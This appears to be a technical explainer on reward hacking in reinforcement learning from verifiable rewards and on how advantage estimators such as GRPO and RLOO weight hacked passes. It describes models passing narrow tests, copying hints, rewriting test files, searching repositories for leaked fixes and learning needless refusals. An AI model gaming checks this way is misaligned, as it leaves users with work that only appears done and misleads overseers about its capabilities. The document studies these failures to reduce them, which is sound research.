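# Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards and the Role of Advantage Estimation

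## Background: training on automatic checks, and what a reward hack is

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results or programming problems with tests. The model produces an answer, the program accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm makes answers like the accepted ones more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models. Earlier training had relied on a reward model, a second network that had learned to score answers. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

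A program that checks whether an answer is correct tests only what its author thought to test, and models sometimes find answers that pass without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature also uses "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and "reward overoptimisation" for much the same thing. Reward hacking can occur in RLVR because even an objective check can be narrow, but the paper reports that many people assume RLVR is safe from it, since a unit test is objective in a way that a human rating is not.

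How quickly a hack becomes common in a model's responses depends partly on the check and partly on the advantage estimator, the rule that uses a batch's rewards to determine how much training raises or lowers the probability of each response.

### One prompt, eight responses

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier, the program that accepts or rejects each response, runs three tests hidden from the model: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5] should give 5, and [9, 7, 8, 1, 4] should give 7. The policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) writes a group of $K = 8$ responses to this prompt. They differ because the model samples its words at random.

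Two of the eight sort the list and treat odd and even lengths properly. Five crash or return the mean. The remaining one sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is wrong for every list of even length whose two middle numbers differ. All three tests happen to use lists of odd length, so it passes. The verifier therefore hands out three rewards of 1 and five of 0, and the algorithm has to turn these into a change in the model's weights $\theta$. The basic recipe is the policy gradient:

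$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R(y)$ is the reward of response $y$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more probable. Each response contributes an update in its own direction, scaled by its reward. Since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), the same reward scales the update for every token in the response, including the irrelevant ones.

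In this raw form the estimate is right on average and very noisy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, traces the noise to the small number of samples in each step and notes that it grows when rewards are mostly 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward before multiplying. This looks like tampering with the objective, but the expected gradient stays the same, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the proof in one line:

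$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the model's weights are, so pushing the model equally towards every possible response has no net effect. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the response whose reward it corrects.

A toy case shows how a baseline affects the noise. Suppose one adjustable number, the log-odds of passing, sets the model's chance of passing, and the model passes half the time. The upward direction is then +0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure, and the true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a pass contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and a failure contributes nothing, so the average is right but every sample is off by 0.25. With $b = 0.5$, a pass contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and a failure −0.5 × −0.5, which both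 equal 0.25, so there is no noise. In real training some noise always remains, and a badly chosen baseline can add more, though it cannot shift the average. But a constant offset in the rewards is often a dominant source of variance, according to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), and the baseline removes it.

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Its sign determines whether the algorithm raises or lowers a response's probability, and its size determines how strongly. If the baseline in the median example is the group's average reward, 3/8, each of the three passes has an advantage of +0.625 and each of the five failures has an advantage of −0.375. The failures now also contribute to training, because the algorithm makes those responses less likely.

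Estimators differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and in how they adjust the difference between the reward and the baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm used in much early training of chat models and by the Tülu team. In language-model training, PPO gets its baseline from a critic, another large network that learns to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. GRPO and its relatives, covered in the next section, have no critic and instead compare responses within a group.

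PPO also introduced ratio clipping, which many later methods kept. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and each step moves the model further from the version that generated the responses. Clipping uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio leaves a band around 1 (say 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. This limits how far one batch can move the model, but changes can still add up over many batches because each new batch resets the old probabilities to those of the current model.

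A KL penalty acts over the whole run. It grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before reinforcement learning. Lambert observes that many RLVR recipes omit it. Without it, only the rewards can pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

### Correct responses, hacks and failures

The eight responses fall into three classes, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines by whether the verifier accepts a response and whether the response is in fact correct. A correct response does the task. A hack is a response that the verifier accepts although it does not do the task, like the median function that works only for lists of odd length. A failure is a response that the verifier rejects. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work. Real verifiers do, but the assumption keeps the algebra short. A hack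 need not be intentional, and whoever wrote the odd-length function may simply have forgotten about even lists.

With these classes, the quantity that RLVR maximises is

$$J = P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{hack})$$

The verifier gives a correct response and a hack the same reward. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the first term to the second therefore changes neither $J$ nor anything the algorithm computes from rewards alone. In the median example, the two good functions and the defective one all receive +0.625. A critic also takes the text as input, so it may assign different values to the tokens of the three functions, but it learns from the same rewards and has no information about which of the three are correct.

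Whether a response is correct or a hack depends on the purpose of the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed check. If both end in the right number, the fabricated argument is arguably fine when only the number matters, but it is a hack when the purpose is to teach the model to reason. The problem is sharper in software tasks, where a model may find the official bug fix in its environment and copy it. The copied code works, so even a perfect test of the code would accept it.

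Moya and colleagues also showed how far the two terms of $J$ can diverge. Their task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose beginning was wrong, so copying the hint produced a hack. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% failures, and then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that a model can earn nearly full reward while rarely being correct. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the setting to be hackable and taught the model the hack beforehand.

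### When is a verifier hackable?

So far "hack" has described a single response, but the standard formal definition concerns reward functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which training actually maximises. The pair is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

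Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair, even though the proxy leaves out a room. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while the owner values the first robot's work at 1 and the second's at 2.

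A single false positive is enough to make a pass/fail verifier hackable. Suppose one policy gives a correct response half the time and fails otherwise, while a second gives a hack 60% of the time and fails otherwise. The verifier ranks the second policy higher, 0.6 against 0.5, even though it never gives a correct response. This is a simple case of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which states that when all randomised policies are available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that score every policy the same. They also found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates that result in corrected form, with a mild extra condition. The finite result is of little help here, because training moves a model's weights through a continuum.

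Practically every real verifier is hackable by this standard, so the definition is a poor tool for telling good verifiers from bad ones. A verifier counts as hackable if some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, whether or not training would lead to that change. Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed a less strict definition, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the model before RLVR, this comes close to testing whether training made the model worse, which is what someone paying for a training run would want to know.

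An invented run shows how the notions differ.

| Stage | Correct | Hacks | Failures | Mean reward | Hacks among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.22 | 9% |
| Middle | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0.65 | 23% |
| End | 35% | 60% | 5% | 0.95 | 63% |

Between the start and the middle of the run, the hack rate (the share of all responses that are hacks) rises from 2% to 15%, yet the model gets much better at the task. Between the middle and the end, reward rises and correctness falls, so these two policies are the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues describe. The final model still passes the comparison that Laidlaw and colleagues make, since its correctness is 35%, up from 20% at the start. Stopping the run halfway would have kept the better model, but the reward column does not show this. The hacked share, in the last column, would have helped, but calculating it requires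 information that the verifier does not supply.

### The problem in late 2026

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, encountered the problem while building training tasks for coding agents, which are models that work in a software repository over many steps. These tasks usually come from real bug fixes. The builder copies the project's repository, resets it to the moment before the fix, and rewards the agent if the tests that came with the fix now pass. But in Git, the standard system for storing a project's history, a reset moves a pointer and deletes nothing. Unless the builder removes the fix, it stays on the disk, and a model that finds it earns the same reward as one that solves the bug itself.

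Gui's test environment had no later commits and no network access, and the agents could read files but not change them. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM. Nearly all of them looked for the answer anyway. Typically a model first tried to solve the task, got stuck, and then searched the repository for later commits. Some went on to search Git's raw object store, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the source code. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at the commit before the fix and that the fix might still be there. It tried the object store, the network and the package caches, found nothing, and then worked on the task. Models looked for the answer on all but two of the 20 tasks. Those two were among the tasks whose rewards varied least from run to run, which Gui treats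 as a sign that a task is easy. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, had only one flagged action, which was looking at installed packages while repairing a build system, an ordinary step in that kind of work.

These were attempts, and none could become a hack in the sense used here because the environment was sealed. Gui's explanation is that the models learned the habit from training environments that did leak. That fits the pattern, but Gui saw only the finished models, not their training, and the study did not include OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen models. The habit is not universal. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that rates of reward hacking in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

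To show that training itself produces hacking, researchers need to train a model against a faulty verifier while knowing the true reward for every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), executable rules compute the exact reward for both the model's decision and its grounds for that decision, and seven degraded verifiers each corrupt one stage of the reward calculation. In the replication runs with one of these verifiers, the model always ended with less true reward than in a control run trained on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

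Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributes to hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, RLVR tolerates false positives well, and any hacking that appears was already in the base model. In the other, training amplifies a small amount of existing hacking. The paper's experiments suggest that much depends on how many prompts a single exploit works on. Hacking rose as the same exploit earned reward on more of the prompts, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

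## Choosing an advantage estimator: what each one does with a hack

People usually choose an advantage estimator for an RLVR run by naming an algorithm in a training library. The main options are PPO with a critic, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++. With a pass/fail verifier, most reduce to a simple function of $k$, the number of passes among the $K$ responses in a group. The function's value at $k = 1$ matters most for reward hacking, since a newly discovered hack is often the only pass on a prompt the model cannot yet solve.

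### PPO: a baseline for every token

All of these methods can use PPO's clipped objective, which for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The methods differ in how they compute $A_t$. PPO takes it from the critic's predictions, through a formula from 2015 called generalised advantage estimation:

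$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$V_t$ is the reward that the critic predicts just before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token, which is zero until the response ends. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the weight given to later tokens. With both set to 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the formula becomes $A_t = R - V_t$, the final reward minus the prediction.

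Suppose that 5% of the responses to a prompt pass, and that one of them passes by rewriting the test file. If nothing similar has occurred in training, $V_t$ stays near 0.05 and every token of that response gets an advantage of about +0.95. Once the critic has learned that rewriting the test file leads to a reward, its prediction jumps towards 1 as soon as the rewriting begins. The tokens that start the rewriting still get about +0.95, but later tokens get an advantage near zero. A well-trained critic therefore concentrates the reinforcement on the step that makes the hack work, as it would on the key step of a proof.

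The main reason to use PPO is this finer assignment of credit, though it also needs only one response per prompt. Its drawback is that it requires training a second large network, which doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems with Python tools. It averaged 21.85% on competition problems with PPO and 22.58% with GRPO.

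### RLOO: the other responses as the baseline

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, has no critic. Its baseline for a response is the mean reward of the other responses in the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, trace the method to work by Kool and colleagues in 2019 and by Ahmadian and colleagues in 2024. Leaving out response $i$ keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, $\bar r$, would violate this condition, but harmlessly:

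$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\Big)$$

The two versions differ only by a constant factor, 15/16 for a group of 16, which a slightly different learning rate would absorb.

With rewards of 0 and 1, each pass gets an advantage of $(K-k)/(K-1)$ when $k$ of the $K$ responses in a group pass. A hack that is the only pass in its group gets 1, whatever the group size, because every other response failed and the baseline is 0. In a group of 16, each pass gets 0.80 if four responses pass and 0.27 if twelve do. The advantage of each pass falls linearly as more responses pass, reaching zero when they all do.

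### GRPO: dividing by the group's standard deviation

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 in their paper on DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics. It subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. (It has nothing to do with the clipping band in PPO's objective, which uses the same letter.)

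For a pass/fail verifier the result depends only on $k$ and $K$. Let a pass earn $d$ more than a failure. The group mean then lies $dk/K$ above the reward of a failure, so a pass exceeds the mean by $d(K-k)/K$ and a failure falls short of it by $dk/K$. Adding up the squared deviations of all $K$ responses gives

$$k\left(\frac{d(K-k)}{K}\right)^2 + (K-k)\left(\frac{dk}{K}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2\,k(K-k)}{K}$$

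Dividing by $K-1$ gives the variance, and its square root is $\sigma$. The standardised advantage of a pass, ignoring $\epsilon$, is therefore

$$\frac{d(K-k)/K}{d\sqrt{k(K-k)/(K(K-1))}} = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and applies it to a programming environment in which a program that passes the tests earns 3.5 and one that compiles but fails them earns 0.5. The next table gives the values for a group of 16, along with the centred advantages for the same rewards.

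| Passes in the group | Standardised advantage of a pass | Standardised advantage of a failure | Centred advantage of a pass (worth 3 more than a failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

The comparison that matters is down each column, since multiplying every advantage by the same number often changes little. This is because AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that with AdamW, a uniform rescaling of the rewards cancels completely if there is no KL penalty and AdamW's stabilising constant is negligible. With a KL penalty, the rescaling does not cancel, because larger advantages count for more relative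 to the penalty.

In the table, a lone pass has 6.7 times the advantage of a pass among twelve after standardising, and 3.75 times after centring alone. Both methods give more weight to rare passes, but the effect is much stronger with standardising.

A lone pass also gets the largest possible standardised advantage. Setting $k = 1$ in the formula gives $(K-1)/\sqrt K$, and Li and colleagues prove that no response can exceed this value under any set of rewards. The limit grows with group size, from 2.47 for 8 responses to 3.75 for 16 and 7.88 for 64, whereas the centred advantage of a lone pass with reward 1 stays just below 1. Enlarging the groups to find more correct solutions to hard problems therefore also gives each rare hack more weight in the update, relative to passes on easier prompts.

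The case for GRPO rests on the same property. If the lone pass is a correct solution to a hard problem, it should be reinforced strongly. The cancellation of $d$ also helps, because a task that rewards a pass with 3 and one that rewards it with 1 are treated equally without any tuning.

### Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++: changing the scaling

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division by $\sigma$ distorts the objective. Prompts on which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail have a small $\sigma$, so they get more weight than prompts of medium difficulty. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), which uses the centred advantage alone:

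$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

This is RLOO's advantage up to the constant factor, so a lone hack has no more than its linear share of extra weight.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so a token in a short response counts for more than a token in a long one. According to the paper, long wrong answers therefore get too small a penalty per token, and the model drifts towards them. In its experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on competition math kept writing longer responses even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO contained this growth, and incorrect answers on the test problems were much shorter.

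Dividing each response's loss by its length also affects how strongly hacks are reinforced. If a group contains a correct solution of 1,000 tokens and a hack of 100 tokens, both have the same advantage, but each token of the hack gets ten times the weight. Hacks that skip the work may well be short, so this averaging can favour them over correct solutions in the same group. The paper found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although PPO's formula does not call for it. Dividing by a constant instead of the response's length removes the effect.

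Hu and colleagues keep a division but compute the standard deviation over the whole batch. Their version for groups, REINFORCE++ with baseline, works in two steps:

$$A'_i = r_i - \bar r_{\text{group}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{A'_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A') + \epsilon}$$

Plain REINFORCE++ deducts a KL penalty from the rewards and then standardises them over the batch, without using a group mean. It therefore works with a single response per prompt.

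In their theoretical argument against GRPO, they correctly say that dividing the reward by the standard deviation gives a biased estimate, because both come from the same few samples. They also say that the advantage explodes when all rewards in a group are nearly equal, but the limit that Li and colleagues prove rules this out as stated. Instead, a tiny difference in reward receives the same advantage as a large one. This problem does not arise with a strict pass/fail verifier, because rewards in a group are either equal or a full step apart.

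The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the tool-use experiment, REINFORCE++ with baseline averaged 24.10%, ahead of GRPO and PPO. When Hu and colleagues also trained on just 30 competition problems, GRPO reached 95% on those and solved none of the following year's problems, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. They cite a large study, ScaleRL, which found batch-wide scaling slightly better than group scaling. But *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared REINFORCE++ with baseline against DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the group's standard deviation, on three models and six benchmarks. DAPO averaged 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher on every model. It differs from REINFORCE++ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling, but the choice of scaling probably makes little difference to accuracy.

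### Two prompts in one batch

A batch might contain two prompts with 16 responses each, each given a reward of 0 or 1. On the hard prompt, only one response passes, and it is a hack. On the easier prompt, eight responses pass. The centred advantage is 0.94 for the hack and 0.50 for each pass on the easier prompt.

GRPO divides each centred advantage by the standard deviation of its own group, which is 0.25 for the hard group and 0.52 for the easier one. The hack therefore gets an advantage of 3.75, while each pass in the easier group gets 0.97. Batch-wide scaling divides both centred advantages by the standard deviation of all 32, which is 0.40.

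| Estimator | Lone hack | Each pass in the other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| GRPO | 3.75 | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| Plain REINFORCE++ | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.0 |

Group scaling thus gives the lone hack about four times the weight of a pass in the other group, and batch-wide scaling gives it about twice the weight. PPO would also give a ratio of about 1.9 at the start of each response if its critic had learned the pass rates of the two prompts.

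At the same overall scale, plain REINFORCE++ (the last row) raises the hack's probability about as much on average as RLOO does, even though it looks like the safest choice. It compares every response with the batch average of 0.28, so each of the 15 failures on the hard prompt gets −0.62, compared with −0.16 when the baseline is the group mean. Pushing the failures down raises the probability of every other response, including the hack. The choice of baseline affects the noise but not the expected gradient. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ does change the expected gradient, so its ratio of 3.9 is a real difference.

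Batch-wide scaling can inflate a hack's advantage when most groups have zero variance, which the small example doesn't show. Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with 16 responses each, and in 63 of the groups the responses all pass or all fail. In the last group, only one response passes, and it is a hack. The batch's standard deviation is then only 0.03, and the hack's advantage is 31. A single hack could therefore dominate a step late in a run, when the model always solves or always fails most prompts. Removing zero-variance groups before computing the standard deviation, as DAPO's sampling does, brings the advantage back to 3.75. Gradient clipping would also limit the hack's effect on the update.

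### A hack and a correct response in the same group

Now suppose that four of 16 responses pass, three of them correct and one a hack. All four get 0.80 from RLOO, 0.75 from Dr. GRPO and 1.68 from GRPO. The proof is short. Each of these advantages is a function of the response's own reward and of the rewards in the group or batch. If two responses in a group have equal rewards, everything that enters the function is equal, and so is the result. RLOO might seem to be an exception because each response has its own baseline, but removing either of two equal rewards leaves the same sum. REINFORCE++ adds only batch statistics, which all responses share. (Its plain version also deducts a KL penalty that depends on the text, but not on whether the response is correct.)

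Thrampoulidis and colleagues write the update for one group in a form that makes the consequence easy to see. Let $\hat\rho = k/K$ be the share of responses that pass, $\hat\nabla_+$ the average direction that makes the passes more probable, and $\hat\nabla_-$ the same for the failures. Without clipping or a KL penalty, and leaving out constant factors, the update is

$$w(\hat\rho)\,\big[\hat\nabla_+ - \hat\nabla_-\big]$$

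where $w = \hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)$ for RLOO and $w = \sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}$ for GRPO. (With the square root, training in effect maximises a transformed pass rate.) The passes can be split further. If $s$ is the hacked share, that is, the share of the group's passes that are hacks, then $\hat\nabla_+ = s\,\hat\nabla_{\text{hack}} + (1-s)\,\hat\nabla_{\text{correct}}$. The choice of estimator changes $w$ and leaves $s$ alone. Within one group, then, RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO all push the model in the same direction, and they differ only in how far.

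Any effect of these estimators on the balance between hacks and correct responses must therefore come from differences between prompts. Li and colleagues found such differences in a programming environment where the model can define its own function for running the tests, which the grader then executes. They took a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its training responses and tested it on 353 new problems. It defined its own test function in 30% of its responses on the third of the problems where it was least often correct, and in 15% on the third where it was most often correct. During the first steps of further training, hacks made up 55 to 63% of the passes they checked in the groups with the fewest passes, compared with 44 to 46% in randomly chosen groups.

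In that environment, an estimator that gives extra weight to rare passes also gives extra weight to hacks. This need not be true elsewhere. On hard math problems with a sound answer check, nearly all lone passes may be correct solutions or lucky guesses, and the extra weight GRPO gives them would mostly help.

### Does a zero-sum advantage prevent hacking?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *ERPO* that normalising advantages within a group prevents reward hacking. Their method adds a bonus for individual tokens to GRPO's advantage, with more weight on tokens where the model was uncertain. It then standardises the advantages in each group so that they sum to zero and have a variance of 1. They argue that a model cannot inflate its advantages by becoming artificially uncertain, because any gain at one token must come with an equal loss elsewhere in the group.

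The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In a group with four hacks and 12 failures, standardising gives each hack +1.68 and each failure −0.56. The sum is zero and the variance is 1, yet the update still makes all four hacks more probable and the failures less probable. A fixed total limits the size of the update but doesn't change its direction. Even with the artificial uncertainty that Yu and colleagues have in mind, a token that earned a larger bonus than the others would still receive a larger advantage.

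Advantages also sum to zero in every group under RLOO, Dr. GRPO and ordinary GRPO, so if this property prevented reward hacking, none of these methods could produce it. Yet in Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, GRPO raised the hacked share from 56.2% to 97.8%, with the same pattern in all five repetitions. With a different starting mixture of responses, the share rose from 61.2% to 99.5%. The experiments in *ERPO* measured accuracy on math benchmarks and response length, and did not test the claim about hacking.

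The zero sum is useful when responses share a beginning. If all the responses in a group start with the same 50 tokens, their pushes on those tokens cancel, as Fontana and colleagues show, and the update acts only on the text after the responses diverge. This works only if every response has the same weight per token. GRPO's original averaging over each response breaks the cancellation, so the shared tokens receive a push that depends on which responses happened to be short. Even when the cancellation holds, it does not favor a correct response over a hack.

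### Experiments that compare estimators

The most direct comparison of hack rates is in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Yao, Wang and colleagues. They trained vision-language models of three sizes to answer questions about images and to refuse risky requests. The reward was deliberately bad and did not depend on the content of the image. It gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase, +1 for a response that merely contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a deduction for length. A much larger model then judged which responses to 500 test questions were hacks, mainly needless refusals.

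| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all three sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all three sizes | | |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when the reward is unreliable and that RLOO should be ruled out. They reason that GRPO's normalisation reduces the effect of extreme rewards, whereas RLOO passes them on in full.

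That explanation is plausible for their reward but does not apply to a pass/fail verifier. In a group of eight where one response uses the phrase and the others earn −1, RLOO gives that response an advantage of 6, while GRPO can give it at most 2.47. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single passing response gets only 1 from RLOO but still gets 2.47 from GRPO.

The runs also differed in ways other than the estimator. RLOO subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, and DAPO used a different loss. Because the KL coefficient was the same, RLOO's larger advantages made the penalty relatively weaker. A ceiling may also have affected the results. A model that answers everything with the phrase is still right to refuse the risky requests, so its hack rate would stay below 100%. RLOO's nearly constant 67 to 68% might be that ceiling. If so, the experiment mostly measures which algorithms reached it within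 two passes over the training data. GRPO's reward rose most slowly, which fits this explanation.

Hu and colleagues suggest the opposite ranking. When they trained a chat model against a learned reward model, GRPO's reward climbed quickly and the policy moved far from the reference model, which they read as a sign of hacking. With REINFORCE++, the policy stayed closer. But distance from the reference model is weak evidence of hacking, since a model that learns something useful also moves away. On a separate chat benchmark, GRPO scored 46.8 and REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, which is practically the same.

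Two other results are relevant but don't settle the question. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model in an environment with a loophole, using RLOO and then GRPO. The model learned to exploit it under both, and a detection score based on reasoning effort rose similarly, but the paper did not compare hack rates. Li and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the division by $\sigma$ on an arithmetic task, while a strong verifier checked some of the passes and penalised the hacks among them. Hacking fell to nearly zero either way. Without the division, the share of correct responses late in training was 4 to 11 percentage points higher, though the model also generated 18 to 30% more text. Because all of these runs included the penalty, they don't show how fast hacking spreads without it.

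None of these experiments measures the hack rate while changing only the estimator and using a plain pass/fail verifier. Such an experiment would not take much compute. In Li and colleagues' programming environment, the hack rate rose from about 24% to 53% in 40 steps of GRPO without any countermeasure, and each run took roughly two hours. Repeating that run without the division by $\sigma$ would be a first test of whether the division affects the hack rate.

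Until someone does this, the choice has to be based on the algebra. If the verifier is poorly tested and many prompts are too hard for the model, centred advantages are the more cautious option, because they roughly halve the relative weight of a lone hack. Rare correct solutions lose the same weight, but the accuracy comparisons so far suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly. If the verifier is sound, there is less reason to give up the extra weight GRPO puts on hard problems.

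The algorithm's name alone doesn't show whether a run divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In Fontana and colleagues' survey of ten GRPO-style methods, DAPO and the original GRPO do, while Dr. GRPO and the version of GRPO in DeepSeek-V3.2 do not. A reliable check is to feed the training code a group with one pass and 15 failures. The pass gets an advantage of 3.75 if the code divides by the standard deviation and 0.94 if it does not.

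## How reward variance sets the size of the learning signal

The comparison of estimators took the number of passes in each group as given. How often each number occurs in a run depends on the acceptance rate $p$, the probability that a response to a given prompt passes, whether it is correct or a hack.

A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of the squared reward is $p$, the same as the mean of the reward. The variance is therefore

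$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

It peaks at 0.25 when half the responses pass and falls to zero at both ends.

The gradient of the pass rate $p$ shrinks with the reward variance, $p(1-p)$, as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In the toy case where a single number $\theta$, the log-odds of passing, determines $p$, the derivative $dp/d\theta$ is exactly $p(1-p)$. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 lifts $p$ from 50% to 52.5%, but only from 1% to 1.1%, or from 99% to 99.1%. For a simplified class of language models in which each prompt has one accepted response, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the gradient of $p$ cannot exceed a constant times $p(1-p)$. The reward therefore provides little learning signal on prompts that the model almost never or almost always passes, whether it passes by correct work or by hacking.

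### How often a group carries any signal

A group is informative if it contains at least one pass and one failure. All $K$ responses pass with probability $p^K$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, which leaves

$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

The probability that a group of 16 responses contains both successes and failures is 15% at $p = 0.01$, almost 100% at 0.5, 56% at 0.95 and 15% at 0.99. If the model cannot solve a prompt but hacks it in 1% of attempts, 85% of the groups for that prompt contain no hack and therefore provide no learning signal.

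*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on each problem over 64 attempts. With groups of 8, 44% of the groups would have zero variance. The share falls to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. The model solved 11% of the problems in either all 64 attempts or none, and the paper treats these as having zero variance at any group size. That is slightly too strong, because 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a pass rate of zero from a pass rate of one in a thousand.

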